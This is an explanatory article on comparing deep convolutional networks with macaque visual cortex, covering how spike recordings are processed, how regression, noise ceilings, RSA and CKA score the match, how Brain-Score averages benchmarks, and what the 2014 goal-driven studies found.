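# Deep neural networks as models of visual cortex: what matching units to neurons does and does not show

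## What are researchers comparing when they compare a network with visual cortex?

Visual cortex is the part of the brain's outer sheet that processes signals from the eyes. A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "car", through a long series of simple calculations. Neuroscientists have used such networks as models of visual cortex since 2014, starting with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included James DiCarlo and Daniel Yamins. Researchers show a monkey and a network the same pictures, record electrical activity in the monkey's visual cortex, and measure how well they can predict the recordings from the network's internal numbers.

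When a network predicts neural responses well, some researchers take this as a sign that it works much as the brain does, while others doubt that this follows. Much of their disagreement depends on what the numbers from the network and the brain are, so it helps to know how researchers obtain them.

### From the eye to IT

Signals from the retina pass through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and enter the cortex at the primary visual area, V1. From there they travel through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, on the lower side of the brain. This chain of areas is the ventral stream. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) estimated that signals take about 10 milliseconds to get from one area to the next, and that image-specific activity first appears across much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches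 the eye. Damage near the start of the stream blinds an animal in part of its visual field. Damage to IT can leave sight intact but make complex objects hard to tell apart, though some experiments have found no such deficit.

The ventral stream almost never receives the same image of an object twice. A car's image on the retina changes whenever the car turns, moves away or passes in front of a different building. Neurons in V1, which fire when an edge of a certain slant falls on a certain small spot, change their activity with each of these changes. IT neurons change their activity less than V1 neurons do. They respond to fairly complex combinations of features over a wide stretch of the visual field (average widths range from 10 to about 25 degrees in the studies DiCarlo and colleagues cite), and a neuron that fires more for a chair than for a face usually still does so when both objects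 move a little or change size. DiCarlo and colleagues call this property tolerance.

A few cells in inferior temporal (IT) cortex come close to being a "chair neuron" or a "face neuron", but most don't. One IT neuron that DiCarlo and colleagues describe, tested with 213 pictures of objects, responded strongly to about a tenth of them and fell below its resting rate for some others. The pictures that excited it had nothing obvious in common. DiCarlo and colleagues call such tuning broad, whereas *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025) describes IT tuning as narrow. The choice of word depends on whether one counts the roughly twenty pictures that work or the nearly two hundred that don't. Categories show up more clearly across many cells. *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* (Tanaka, 2017) reports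 the responses of 674 IT cells, recorded one or two at a time over several months, to 1,084 object images. Two objects of the same category tended to produce similar patterns over the whole set of cells.

### How a response becomes one number

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that an electrode can pick up from outside the cell. The recordings behind the first network comparisons came from two macaques. *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates* (Majaj, Hong and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account of the method. Surgeons placed three grids of electrodes in each animal, one in V4 and two in IT. Each grid had 96 working electrodes, 1.5 millimetres long and 400 micrometres apart. The researchers kept the 296 of these 576 electrodes that picked up the strongest responses to a separate set of pictures. Of those, 128 were in V4 and 168 in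 IT.

The monkeys' only task was to keep their eyes on a dot, for which they got juice. Pictures appeared at the centre of gaze for 100 milliseconds each, with 100 milliseconds of blank grey screen in between. The 5,760 pictures were computer renderings of 64 objects in varying positions, sizes and poses, each on a random natural background. Each picture appeared at least 28 times, and typically about 50.

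To turn these recordings into a table of numbers, Majaj and colleagues first counted a spike whenever the voltage on an electrode crossed a threshold, set at three times the typical size of the background fluctuations. They then counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, subtracted that day's average count for a blank screen, and divided by the standard deviation of the electrode's responses to all the day's pictures. If an electrode picks up 9 spikes after a picture of a car and an average of 3 after a blank screen, and its responses have a standard deviation of 2, the result for that showing is (9 − 3) / 2 = 3. The electrode's response to the car picture is the average of these results over all showings of that picture.

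Researchers have to average the responses because a neuron's spike count varies each time the same picture is shown. They use this time window because it covers the first wave of activity in IT. DiCarlo and colleagues think this wave reflects a largely one-way sweep up the stream, before signals from later areas back to earlier ones have much effect. Most of the networks in these comparisons also pass signals in only one direction.

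A single count per picture discards how the response changes over time, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Majaj and colleagues tried finer time divisions and found that they did not improve predictions of which objects people find hard to recognise. But *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) reports that a decoder (a program that reads information out of the recordings) did better on every electrode grid with the full time course than with only the 70–170 millisecond average. So the average seems good enough for predicting which objects people find hard, but it loses some of the information that the neurons carry.

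### What the papers call a neuron

An electrode in cortex often picks up spikes from several cells near its tip. If the experimenter counts every threshold crossing, as Majaj and colleagues mostly did, the count includes spikes from all those cells and is called multi-unit activity. To separate the cells, researchers use spike sorting, in which software assigns each spike to a cell according to features such as the shape of its pulse. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, did this for recordings from the same grids. They isolated 160 single cells in IT, with only 6 repeats per picture, and kept the 40 most consistent cells.

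Most of the famous results rest on unsorted spike counts, though the published wording can easily hide this. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues call the same 168 electrodes "168 IT neurons" in one place and "multiunit sites" in another. Papers still do this. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) selects the 50 most reliable multi-unit channels from each visual area, then calls them "50 neurons" a few lines later. The neutral term is "neural site", meaning one recording channel, whether it carries signals from one cell or several.

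The cells recorded at a site may also change over time. Majaj and colleagues recorded over many days and say they cannot guarantee they had the same cells on each. As a check, they compared averages of six showings from one day with averages of six showings from different days, and the patterns of recognition performance decoded from IT were similar (a correlation of about 0.91). That is reassuring about the population as a whole, but it doesn't show whether any particular electrode recorded the same cells in the last week as in the first. The data are still useful for predicting responses, but this uncertainty matters a good deal for claims that part of a network matches a neuron.

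Newer data sets differ in how many pictures they use and how often they repeat each one. Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, recorded from V1, V4 and IT of macaques with far more pictures, again using multi-unit counts. According to *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), which uses these data, the monkeys saw 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object only once, and a further 100 photographs 30 times each. The responses to the larger set are therefore single and noisy. The *Triple-N Dataset* (2025) has only 1,000 photographs, each shown 4 to 8 times, but it contains more than 30,000 visually responsive units after spike sorting. These were recorded in five macaques with Neuropixels probes, which are thin needles with many recording contacts.

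### What a network computes

Researchers usually use convolutional networks for this work. The design goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima's work around 1980 and borrows from what physiologists had found in V1. Each layer of the network applies the same few operations to the output of the layer below.

The first operation is filtering. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights. The program lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. If black is 0 and white is 1, the sum is 3 over a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, 0 over an evenly grey patch, and −3 over a patch that is white on the left and black on the right. This filter therefore detects vertical edges that are dark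 on the left and light on the right. The program repeats the sum at each position in the image, a process called convolution. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map of the image.

The network then applies a threshold, which in the common version sets every negative sum to 0, so an edge of the wrong polarity produces no output. Pooling replaces the values in a small neighbourhood with their maximum or average, so a slight shift of the edge makes little difference. Normalisation rescales the results into a standard range. In the lecture *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation*, Yamins (2017) compares filters to patterns of synaptic strength, pooling to the complex cells of V1, and normalisation to inhibition between competing neurons. These analogies motivated the design, which was not copied from measured circuits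 in V4 or IT.

A unit is one element of a layer, such as one filter at one position, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Units in each layer after the first combine outputs from the layer before, so units in later layers depend on larger and more complicated parts of the image. In the last layers of many networks, units are no longer arranged by image position, and each one depends on the whole image.

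The weights come from training. They start at random values, and the program runs a labelled photograph through the network and computes an error, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. For every weight it then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − λ × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

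λ is a small number that sets the size of the step, and the slope is an average over a batch of photographs. After millions of repetitions, the network labels new photographs well. Earlier models of the ventral stream, such as HMAX, had fewer layers, and researchers mostly tuned their settings by hand or fitted them to much smaller sets of images.

Yamins's group optimised networks to recognise objects and only afterwards compared them with the brain. This is now called the goal-driven approach. They didn't fit all the weights directly to recordings from neurons because, Yamins says in the lecture, there weren't enough neural data to determine so many weights. For a fair comparison, the network must not have trained on the test pictures. Yamins describes removing from the training photographs every category that occurred in the monkeys' pictures, such as cars, faces and chairs. The training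 is still very different from a monkey's experience growing up. One network that Cadieu and colleagues tested had trained on about 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories, while the macaques had no labels and little or no experience of several of the objects they were shown.

### Two tables with the same rows

Researchers end up comparing two tables in which each row is an image. In the first table each column is a unit from one chosen layer, and in the second each column is a neural site. The sizes below come from a comparison by Cadieu and colleagues, who used 1,960 images, 168 sites in IT and the 4,096 units in the next-to-last layer of a network. The entries are made up for illustration.

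| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | … | Unit 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (car) | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | … | 0.0 |
| 2 (face) | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | … | 0.9 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 1,960 (chair) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | … | 0.0 |

| Image | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | … | Site 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (car) | 3.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | … | 1.1 |
| 2 (face) | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | … | −0.5 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
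| 1,960 (chair) | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | … | 0.3 |

A negative entry in the second table means that the site fired less than it did for a blank screen.

Only the rows of the two tables match. No list pairs units with sites, so researchers need a rule to connect the columns before they can compare the tables. Most use regression, which predicts each site's response from a weighted sum of many units' responses.

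The columns also differ in completeness and noise. The 4,096 units are the whole layer, and they give exactly the same numbers whenever the same image goes in. The 168 sites are a tiny sample from an area with millions of neurons. The researchers picked sites that responded strongly, and the recordings still contain some noise after 47 repeats. This is why researchers usually score a prediction against a noise ceiling, the best result any model could reach. In one analysis, Cadieu and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by sampling equal numbers of units and sites and adding artificial noise to the units.

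### From prediction to explanation

People draw several conclusions from a good match between the two tables, and the conclusions differ a lot in how much they ask of the evidence. They form a chain:

1. The network predicts the brain's responses. For images that played no part in the fitting, the unit table yields good estimates of the site table.
2. The network represents images as the brain does. Images that produce similar patterns across the units also produce similar patterns across the neurons, and the information takes the same form in both.
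3. The network's parts correspond to the brain's parts. Its layers match visual areas, its units match neurons or groups of neurons, and its operations match what the circuits between them do.
4. The network explains how the brain works. It shows which parts and interactions in the brain produce the responses, and so why they come out as they do.

Writers can move from predicting neural responses to making claims about the brain's mechanisms within a single paragraph. In the summary of their 2014 paper, Yamins and colleagues start with the prediction of responses in V4 and IT and go on to suggest that "a process of biological performance optimization directly shaped neural mechanisms". Cadieu and colleagues, from the same laboratory in the same year, were more careful and wrote that it "is yet to be determined" whether the networks rely on mechanisms similar to the primate's.

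The evidence needed to settle the last claim depends partly on what one wants explained. DiCarlo and colleagues argued in 2012 that the best explanation of a phenomenon lies one level below it. On that view, the firing of the IT population explains how a monkey recognises a chair, and the wiring between neurons explains the firing. A network might therefore account well for the step from IT activity to recognition and still have the wiring wrong.

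## How is a neuron's response predicted from a network's units, and how is the fit scored?

When researchers say that a network predicts the brain's responses, they have usually fitted a regression. To estimate one site's response to an image, they multiply each unit's activation by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant. Yamins and colleagues call the result a "synthetic neuron". The activations are called features, and the features and fitted weights together form an encoding model of that site.

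Suppose that site 1 in the previous section's made-up tables has a weight of 1.2 for unit 2, 0.5 for unit 3 and 0 for every other unit, with a constant of 0.2. For the car picture, the estimate is (1.2 × 2.1) + (0.5 × 0.4) + 0.2 = 2.92, and the measured response was 3.0. For the face, the estimate is 0.2 and the measured response was 0.4. Each site gets its own weights, so 168 sites and 4,096 units need 688,128 weights. Yamins and colleagues point out that these final weights are the only part of the model fitted to neural data.

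### Fitting the weights

Researchers first divide the images into a set for fitting and a set for testing. With 1,960 images, they might fit on 1,568 and test on the other 392. If the model has a weight for each of 4,096 units, it has more weights than fitting images, so infinitely many sets of weights will reproduce the 1,568 responses exactly, even if the responses are random numbers. Most of those sets would predict responses to new images badly, so researchers reduce the number of predictors, constrain the weights, or do both.

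Principal component analysis replaces the units with a smaller set of weighted combinations that keep as much as possible of the variation in activations across images. It does not use the neural responses, so it can discard a faint pattern that matters for a site. Partial least squares instead picks the combinations that vary most closely with the neural responses, so it must run on the fitting images alone. Random projection combines thousands of units into fewer variables using random weights, which takes little computing and roughly preserves the distances between images.

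These methods are partly interchangeable. Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by how well they match neural and behavioural data, used principal components followed by partial least squares. *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, a 2021 study of rodent visual cortex, replaced these with random projection and ridge regression, and tested the new combination on Brain-Score's recordings from 256 cells in V4 and IT.

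Ridge regression is the common way to hold the weights in check. It picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights, and they have an exact formula:

ŵ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here y holds the site's responses to the n fitting images, and X is the table of features, with a row for each image and a column for each of the p units. Researchers first center y and each column of X by subtracting the mean. The formula gives ŵ, a list of p weights. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the p-by-p table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0, the formula is ordinary regression, which has no unique solution if there are more units than images.

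With a single unit, the formula becomes ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + α). If Σxy is 80 and Σx² is 100, the weight is 0.8 without a penalty and 0.4 with α = 100. For a unit that barely varies, with Σxy = 0.8 and Σx² = 1, the weight is also 0.8 without a penalty but about 0.008 with α = 100. Ridge regression therefore relies mostly on patterns of activation that vary a lot from image to image. This is one reason a layer's score can depend on its effective dimensionality, the number of independent directions over which its activations spread.

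To set α, researchers fit the weights on part of the fitting images with several values of α and keep the value that best predicts the remaining fitting images. They must not use the test images for this. This kind of ridge regression is the default among the 21 metrics in BBScore, a benchmarking toolkit described in a Stanford lecture of the same name (Kazemian and Al-Karkari, 2026).

The fitted weights then produce a prediction for every test image, and researchers correlate the predictions with the site's measured responses:

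r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where pᵢ and yᵢ are the predicted and measured responses to test image i, and p̄ and ȳ are their averages. The square of r is the share of the variance that the predictions account for, once one allows them a free scale and offset. If every prediction were twice as large, r would stay the same, so a model can score well with predictions that are far off in absolute size.

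The difficulty of the test depends on how the test images differ from the images used for fitting. In the recordings from the 64 objects, a random test picture usually shows an object that also appears in the fitting pictures, at another size or angle and against another background. Yamins and colleagues added two harder tests for their comparison of whole populations. In one, they fitted the weights on pictures of 32 objects and tested them on the other 32. In the other, they fitted the weights on half of the categories and tested them on the rest.

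### Choosing the layer

A modern network can have dozens of layers, and no anatomical rule determines which one to compare with IT. Many researchers fit and score all the layers and report the best one. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), which compares language models with human brain scans, does this. The argument for this approach is that layers differ in how abstract their features are, so choosing the best one scores each model at its most brain-like stage.

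A layer's score on a limited set of test images is partly luck, so reporting the highest score among a network's layers tends to overestimate how well the chosen layer predicts. If ten layers would all score 0.50 on an unlimited supply of images, and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will average about 0.53. With fifty layers it will average about 0.545, so a deeper network tends to score higher even if its layers predict no better. The real gain is smaller because layers share much of their error, since they are tested on the same images and neighbouring layers have similar features. Choosing the layer on one set of images and scoring it on another removes this bias.

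The rule for choosing a layer can also change which models look good. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compares three trained vision models with four baselines that involve no learning, one of them raw pixels. The target is the set of known factors from which a program generated the images, not brain data. When every model got its best layer for each test condition, a baseline rivalled a trained model in one of the twelve pairings. When every model had to use a layer at the same relative depth, baselines did so in five pairings, and raw pixels beat all three trained models. A model with many layers gains a good deal from free choice, while raw pixels gain nothing because they have only one "layer".

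Researchers can run only a limited set of Brain-Score's benchmarks, the public ones, on their own computers. They must submit a network to the website to get a score on all the benchmarks. If they choose a layer using only the public benchmarks, picking one that scored well by chance can't inflate the scores on the others.

### The noise ceiling

Because the recordings are noisy, even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1 with them. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated a neuron's responses to 362 stimuli, with four repeats of each, and scored a model that exactly matched the neuron's true average responses. Its r² averaged 0.67, so noise alone made the model appear to miss about a third of the variance in the neuron's responses.

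To find the noise ceiling, write the site's average response to an image as Y = s + e, where s is the average one would get from endless repeats and e is the noise that remains after m repeats. Let Vₛ be the variance of s across images and Vₑ the variance of the noise in a single showing. Averaging m showings cuts the noise variance to Vₑ/m, so the reproducible share of the variance in Y, known as the reliability, is

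ρ = Vₛ / (Vₛ + Vₑ/m)

The best possible model predicts s itself, and s correlates with Y at √ρ, so the ceiling is √ρ for r and ρ for r². *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) gives the full proof.

Nobody can observe s directly, but the repeats allow an estimate of ρ. Researchers split each image's repeats at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two lists of averages across images. The halves share the same s, but each has its own noise with variance 2Vₑ/m, because it averages only m/2 showings. Their correlation is therefore

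r_half = Vₛ / (Vₛ + 2Vₑ/m)

This is the reliability of an experiment with half as many repeats, so it is too low for the full average. Solving this equation for Vₑ/m and putting the result into the formula for ρ gives

ρ = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 for a problem with mental tests. Researchers usually repeat the split many times and average the results, because the result of any single split depends partly on chance.

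Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.60. The reliability of the full average is then 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75, so a quarter of the variance in the site's averages is noise and the highest possible r is √0.75, or about 0.87. A network whose predictions correlate with the averages at 0.55 explains 0.55² = 0.3025 of the total variance, which is 0.3025 / 0.75, or about 40%, of the explainable variance.

It is easy to get the last step wrong by dividing r by the reliability instead of by its square root. Squaring the result then gives the same network a score of (0.55 / 0.75)², or about 54%. Something like this seems to have happened in practice. Pospisil and Bair tested several published corrections on simulated data, including one they attribute to Yamins and colleagues. In a noisy case where the model truly explained 0.5 of the variance, that correction gave 1.04 on average. The reliability in this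 simulation works out at 0.5, and the uncorrected r² averaged 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.5 gives the right answer, while dividing it by 0.5² gives 1.0, very close to the 1.04 they found. The mistake matters much less for good recordings, and at a reliability of 0.9 it would raise a score by about a ninth.

The derivation of split-half estimates assumes that every showing of a picture has the same expected response and independent noise of equal size. An electrode that picks up different cells in different weeks breaks that assumption. The estimates are also somewhat biased in small samples and behave badly when the halves hardly correlate. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* describes a typical data set for this method as hundreds of images with about 50 repeats each, but many newer data sets have far fewer repeats. Which estimator to use was still an open question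 in November 2026, when *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) made recommendations from first principles.

To correct r² without the split, Pospisil and Bair measure the variance between repeats directly and subtract its contribution from the numerator and the denominator. They also compute a confidence interval for each neuron. In many cases it ran from 0 to 1, so the recording couldn't be used to distinguish a perfect model from a useless one. In three sets of V4 recordings, between 3% and 23% of the data fell short of even a lenient standard for signal relative to noise.

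With this method, a deep network that had won a contest in predicting V4 responses explained on average 57% of the explainable variance at multi-unit sites but only 35% in single neurons. Noisier recordings can't account for this gap, because the correction had already removed that effect. So a score for multi-unit sites, which most of the well-known results use, may not hold for individual cells.

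After correcting each site's score, researchers need one number for the area. Yamins and colleagues take the median over sites, which keeps a few extreme values from changing the result much. Correction can produce such values. One very noisy neuron in Pospisil and Bair's data, from a motion area of the cortex, scored 1.81, although no model can explain more than 100% of the variance. But the median hides the spread. A median of 50% could come from a network that explains about half of the variance at every site, or from one that does very well on nearly half of the sites, fails on nearly half, and scores near 50% only on the few in between.

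Because brains differ, a network that reached the noise ceiling would probably predict a monkey's neurons better than another monkey's neurons could. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should pass when it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. To apply this standard, researchers need to decide which maps from one animal's responses to another's to allow, which is the problem inter-animal transforms address.

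### Comparing without fitted weights

A weighted sum is flexible, so a good score may be partly due to the 4,096 fitted weights. Two widely used measures fit no weights and instead compare how images relate to each other in the network with how they relate to each other in the brain.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, starts by measuring how differently the network responds to each pair of images. In the most common version, the dissimilarity of images i and j is

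dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the row of activations for image i and corr is the correlation across units. A pair that produces the same pattern gets 0, and a pair with opposite patterns gets 2. Researchers compute the same quantity, eᵢⱼ, from the rows of the site table. The score is then

RSA = rank correlation between dᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼ, over all pairs with i < j

A rank correlation uses only the order of the pairs, from most to least similar. For 64 objects, there are 2,016 pairs. The number of units doesn't need to match the number of sites, because each table is reduced to a list with one value per pair of objects.

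RSA doesn't measure how any single neuron behaves, and because it uses ranks, it also discards how large the differences between pairs are. It uses all of a layer's units without reweighting them. If a tenth of the units matched IT perfectly and the rest responded to something irrelevant, regression could find the matching tenth, while RSA would give a low score. But RSA needs fewer images than regression, which is why the study of creative thinking used it.

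Some published RSA results, however, use fitted weights. Yamins and colleagues first fitted the network to each site, then computed the dissimilarities from the predicted responses. Kazemian and Al-Karkari's toolkit offers a similar hybrid alongside plain RSA. A high score from the hybrid can't show that the network already arranged the images as the brain does before fitting.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses similarities in place of dissimilarities and keeps their sizes. Take X as the unit table and Y as the site table, and subtract the average from every column of each. For every pair of images, multiply the two rows of X entry by entry and add up the products. The results form a table K = XXᵀ, and the same steps with Y give L = YYᵀ. The usual linear version of the measure is

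CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of images. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when the two similarity tables are the same apart from an overall scale.

CKA does not depend on which unit carries which signal. If a network has two units, u₁ and u₂, that vary independently and by the same amount, and a brain has two neurons that respond as u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, the CKA score is exactly 1, yet neither neuron correlates with either unit at more than 0.71. One-to-one matching, which pairs each neuron with a single unit, would detect this difference. CKA also gives very little weight to faint patterns. If the network and the brain share one pattern across images, and each also has a second pattern, unrelated to the other's, with a tenth of the standard deviation, CKA is still 0.9999. Any fine distinction between objects that the brain carries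 in a faint pattern would therefore hardly affect the score.

Regression, RSA and CKA can therefore rank the same networks differently without any of them being wrong. Of the three, regression allows the most freedom in how units combine. It also measures only how well units predict sites, while reverse predictivity measures how well sites predict units.

### How Brain-Score combines its benchmarks

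Brain-Score, which began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, is a platform that runs uploaded networks on a series of benchmarks. Each benchmark pairs a data set with a scoring method. The neural benchmarks cover V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the behavioural ones compare a network's choices and mistakes in recognising images with those of people or monkeys. MIT Quest, which now develops the platform with EPFL in Lausanne, says that it covers dozens of experimental data sets and, since version 2.0, language as well as vision.

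In 2026 each benchmark still returns a score between 0 and 1 after correction by its ceiling. Brain-Score's documentation, *Benchmarks*, gives the example of a network that scores 0.8 where the ceiling is also 0.8, and so receives a 1. On the code's introductory page, a network with a raw score of 0.2255 on IT recordings with a ceiling of 0.8158 receives a final score of 0.0764, which is (0.2255 / 0.8158)². If that ceiling is a reliability and not the square root of one, this is the same mistake as before, and the share of explainable variance should be about 0.062. The error would inflate every network's score on the benchmark by roughly the same factor, so the order of the networks would hardly change. But it would inflate percentages from noisy data sets more than percentages from clean ones.

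In December 2025, Brain-Score's leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their scores on all benchmarks. The rationale in Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* is that the best model "should explain all neural and behavioral data". *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), which uses the scores, describes the overall vision score in April 2026 as a summary of both neural and behavioural benchmarks.

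A plain average weights neural and behavioural data equally only if their scores vary by similar amounts. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found that behavioural scores varied more from network to network. The best behavioural scores were about 0.6, and the best neural scores were about 0.5. Behavioural scores accounted for 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores for 33.33%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The two networks at the top of the leaderboard ranked 71st and 75th on neural data.

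Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of averaging. The first rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread before combining them. This barely changed the order of the networks (its rank correlation with the original was 0.92), but a network's score shifts whenever someone submits another network. The second ranks the networks on each benchmark and averages the ranks, which discards how far apart their scores are. This order correlated with the original at only 0.47. *NeuralBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for models of brain recordings, averages ranks.

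The benchmarks disagree with one another, so better averaging won't settle what a single score should mean. Across 80 networks and 69 measures, the average correlation between two measures was 0.198. Ahlert and colleagues take this as a sign that, if the measures are sound, similarity to human perception has several separate dimensions. The overall rank is a poor guide to how well a network predicts IT neurons, and the separate IT score is the figure to use.

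## What did the first comparisons find?

The first large comparison of networks with IT tested whether networks that recognise objects better also predict IT responses better. Yamins, Hong and colleagues reasoned in *Predicting IT and V4 Neural Responses With Performance-Optimized Neural Networks*, a short summary of their 2014 work, that this should be true if IT developed to recognise objects despite changes in position, size and angle. The test required many networks of very different ability.

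### Nearly six thousand candidates

The neural data were the IT and V4 responses to the rendered pictures of 64 objects in eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each candidate network had one to three layers and was defined by 57 settings, such as the number of layers, the size of the filters, the thresholds and the kind of pooling. The filter weights were drawn at random from a range that the settings determined. Optimising a network meant searching for good settings, not adjusting the weights step by step as in later networks.

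Yamins and colleagues drew the settings of 2,016 candidate networks at random. Another 2,043 came from a search for settings that gave accurate recognition, and 1,876 from a search for settings that gave good predictions of IT. To measure recognition, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's top layer to tell the eight categories apart.

Among the randomly drawn networks, recognition accuracy and IT prediction correlated at r = 0.55, so accuracy accounted for about 30% of the variation in how well the networks predicted IT. Among the networks from the search for accuracy, which used no neural data, the correlation was 0.78, so accuracy accounted for about 61%. Some of this increase may have arisen because the search probably covered a wider range of accuracy than the random draws did, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation.

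The best networks from the search for recognition accuracy predicted IT as well as the best networks from the search for IT prediction, but the networks chosen for IT prediction were less accurate at recognition. No single network setting, including the size of the image region that top-layer units cover, correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as accuracy did. Within this family of networks, recognition accuracy was therefore a good guide to how well a network would predict IT, though the link weakened later as networks became much more accurate.

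### The HMO network and its rivals

Networks with up to three layers perform poorly when objects vary a lot in position, size and angle. Yamins and colleagues therefore built a larger network using a procedure they called hierarchical modular optimisation, or HMO. It searches for a network that does well on a task, gives more weight to the pictures this network gets wrong, searches again, and combines the networks it has found. They ran it on pictures that shared no objects, categories or backgrounds with the ones the monkeys saw. This produced a four-layer network with 1,250 units in its top layer.

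Its main rival among models of the ventral stream was HMAX, which Tomaso Poggio and colleagues developed from the late 1990s. HMAX extends David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's proposal that "complex" cells in V1, which tolerate small shifts of an edge, combine the signals of "simple" cells, which don't. HMAX repeats this arrangement up the hierarchy. One stage measures how well each part of the image matches a set of stored patterns, and the next keeps only the strongest match in each neighbourhood. Its designers took many of its settings from measurements of the ventral stream.

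When the pictures varied little, HMAX and even simpler models were nearly as accurate as people and a classifier using responses from the IT sites. When the pictures varied a lot, HMAX did worse than a classifier using responses from the V4 sites, even after training on the test pictures. The HMO network matched the accuracy of the IT classifier at every level of variation. The next table shows the median share of explainable variance that each set of features predicted, from the figures of Yamins and colleagues.

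| Features | IT sites | V4 sites |
|---|---|---|
| V1-like model | 16% | 11% |
| V2-like model | 26% | 34% |
| HMAX | 25% | 24% |
| HMO, layer 1 | 4% | 8% |
| HMO, layer 2 | 21% | 48% |
| HMO, layer 3 | 36% | 52% |
| HMO, top layer | 48% | 33% |
| Category labels only | 15% | 8% |

The top layer's IT score was 48.5%, nearly twice that of the best earlier model. HMAX, which was designed to model the higher ventral stream, scored no higher than a model of V2.

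These percentages reflect what was possible in 2014, and they may be somewhat too high even for that year. The noise correction that Pospisil and Bair attribute to this group inflates scores when recordings are noisy. But it inflates every model's score at a given site by the same factor, so HMO would still score higher than its rivals without the inflation.

### What category labels alone can predict

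HMO may have predicted IT simply because it recognised objects accurately. Many IT sites respond more to some categories than to others, and any accurate recogniser must carry signals that separate the categories, so perhaps any such model would predict IT, however it worked.

To test this, Yamins and colleagues used a hypothetical "ideal observer" that has perfect information about each picture's category and no other information. Its feature table has a column for each category, with a 1 if the picture belongs to that category and a 0 if it doesn't. Regression on this table can predict only one response per category at each site, so it predicts the same response to every car, whatever the car's size or the direction it faces.

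This observer explained 15% of the variance in IT, while HMO explained 48.5%. Much of what HMO predicts must therefore be differences between pictures of the same category. A second observer, given all the variables of each picture, including its category, also predicted IT significantly less well than HMO.

The control leaves open whether a network must be optimised for recognition to predict those differences. The V2-like model recognised objects poorly when they varied a lot, yet it beat the category observer by 11 points. A network of the same design, optimised for a very different task, might also have done well. The evidence that recognition matters is the correlation across the candidates. Yamins and colleagues concluded that accuracy and a layered architecture work together, and that neither is sufficient alone.

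### V4 and the argument from the task

V4 is a harder test because its sites show little preference for categories. The category observer scored only 8% there, which Yamins and colleagues treat as effectively nothing. HMO's middle layers had been optimised only to supply useful inputs to the layers above, yet the third layer explained 51.7% of the variance in V4, well above the top layer's 33% and the V2-like model's 34.1%. The second layer came close, at 48%, so the result distinguishes the middle layers from the first and top layers but does not identify a single layer with V4. DiCarlo's laboratory later tested such predictions more severely by using a network to design images that would drive chosen V4 sites.

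The authors argue from the two results together that evolution and development selected IT for recognising objects, and V4 for supplying IT with the input this requires. On this view, a network with roughly the right architecture develops similar features when trained on the same task. This reasoning underlies the goal-driven approach, and it changes what counts as an explanation of a neuron's responses. Earlier researchers had tried to describe V4 neurons by the shapes they prefer, such as particular curves. On the goal-driven view, researchers can predict a V4 neuron's responses without such a description, and explain them by the task the whole system performs.

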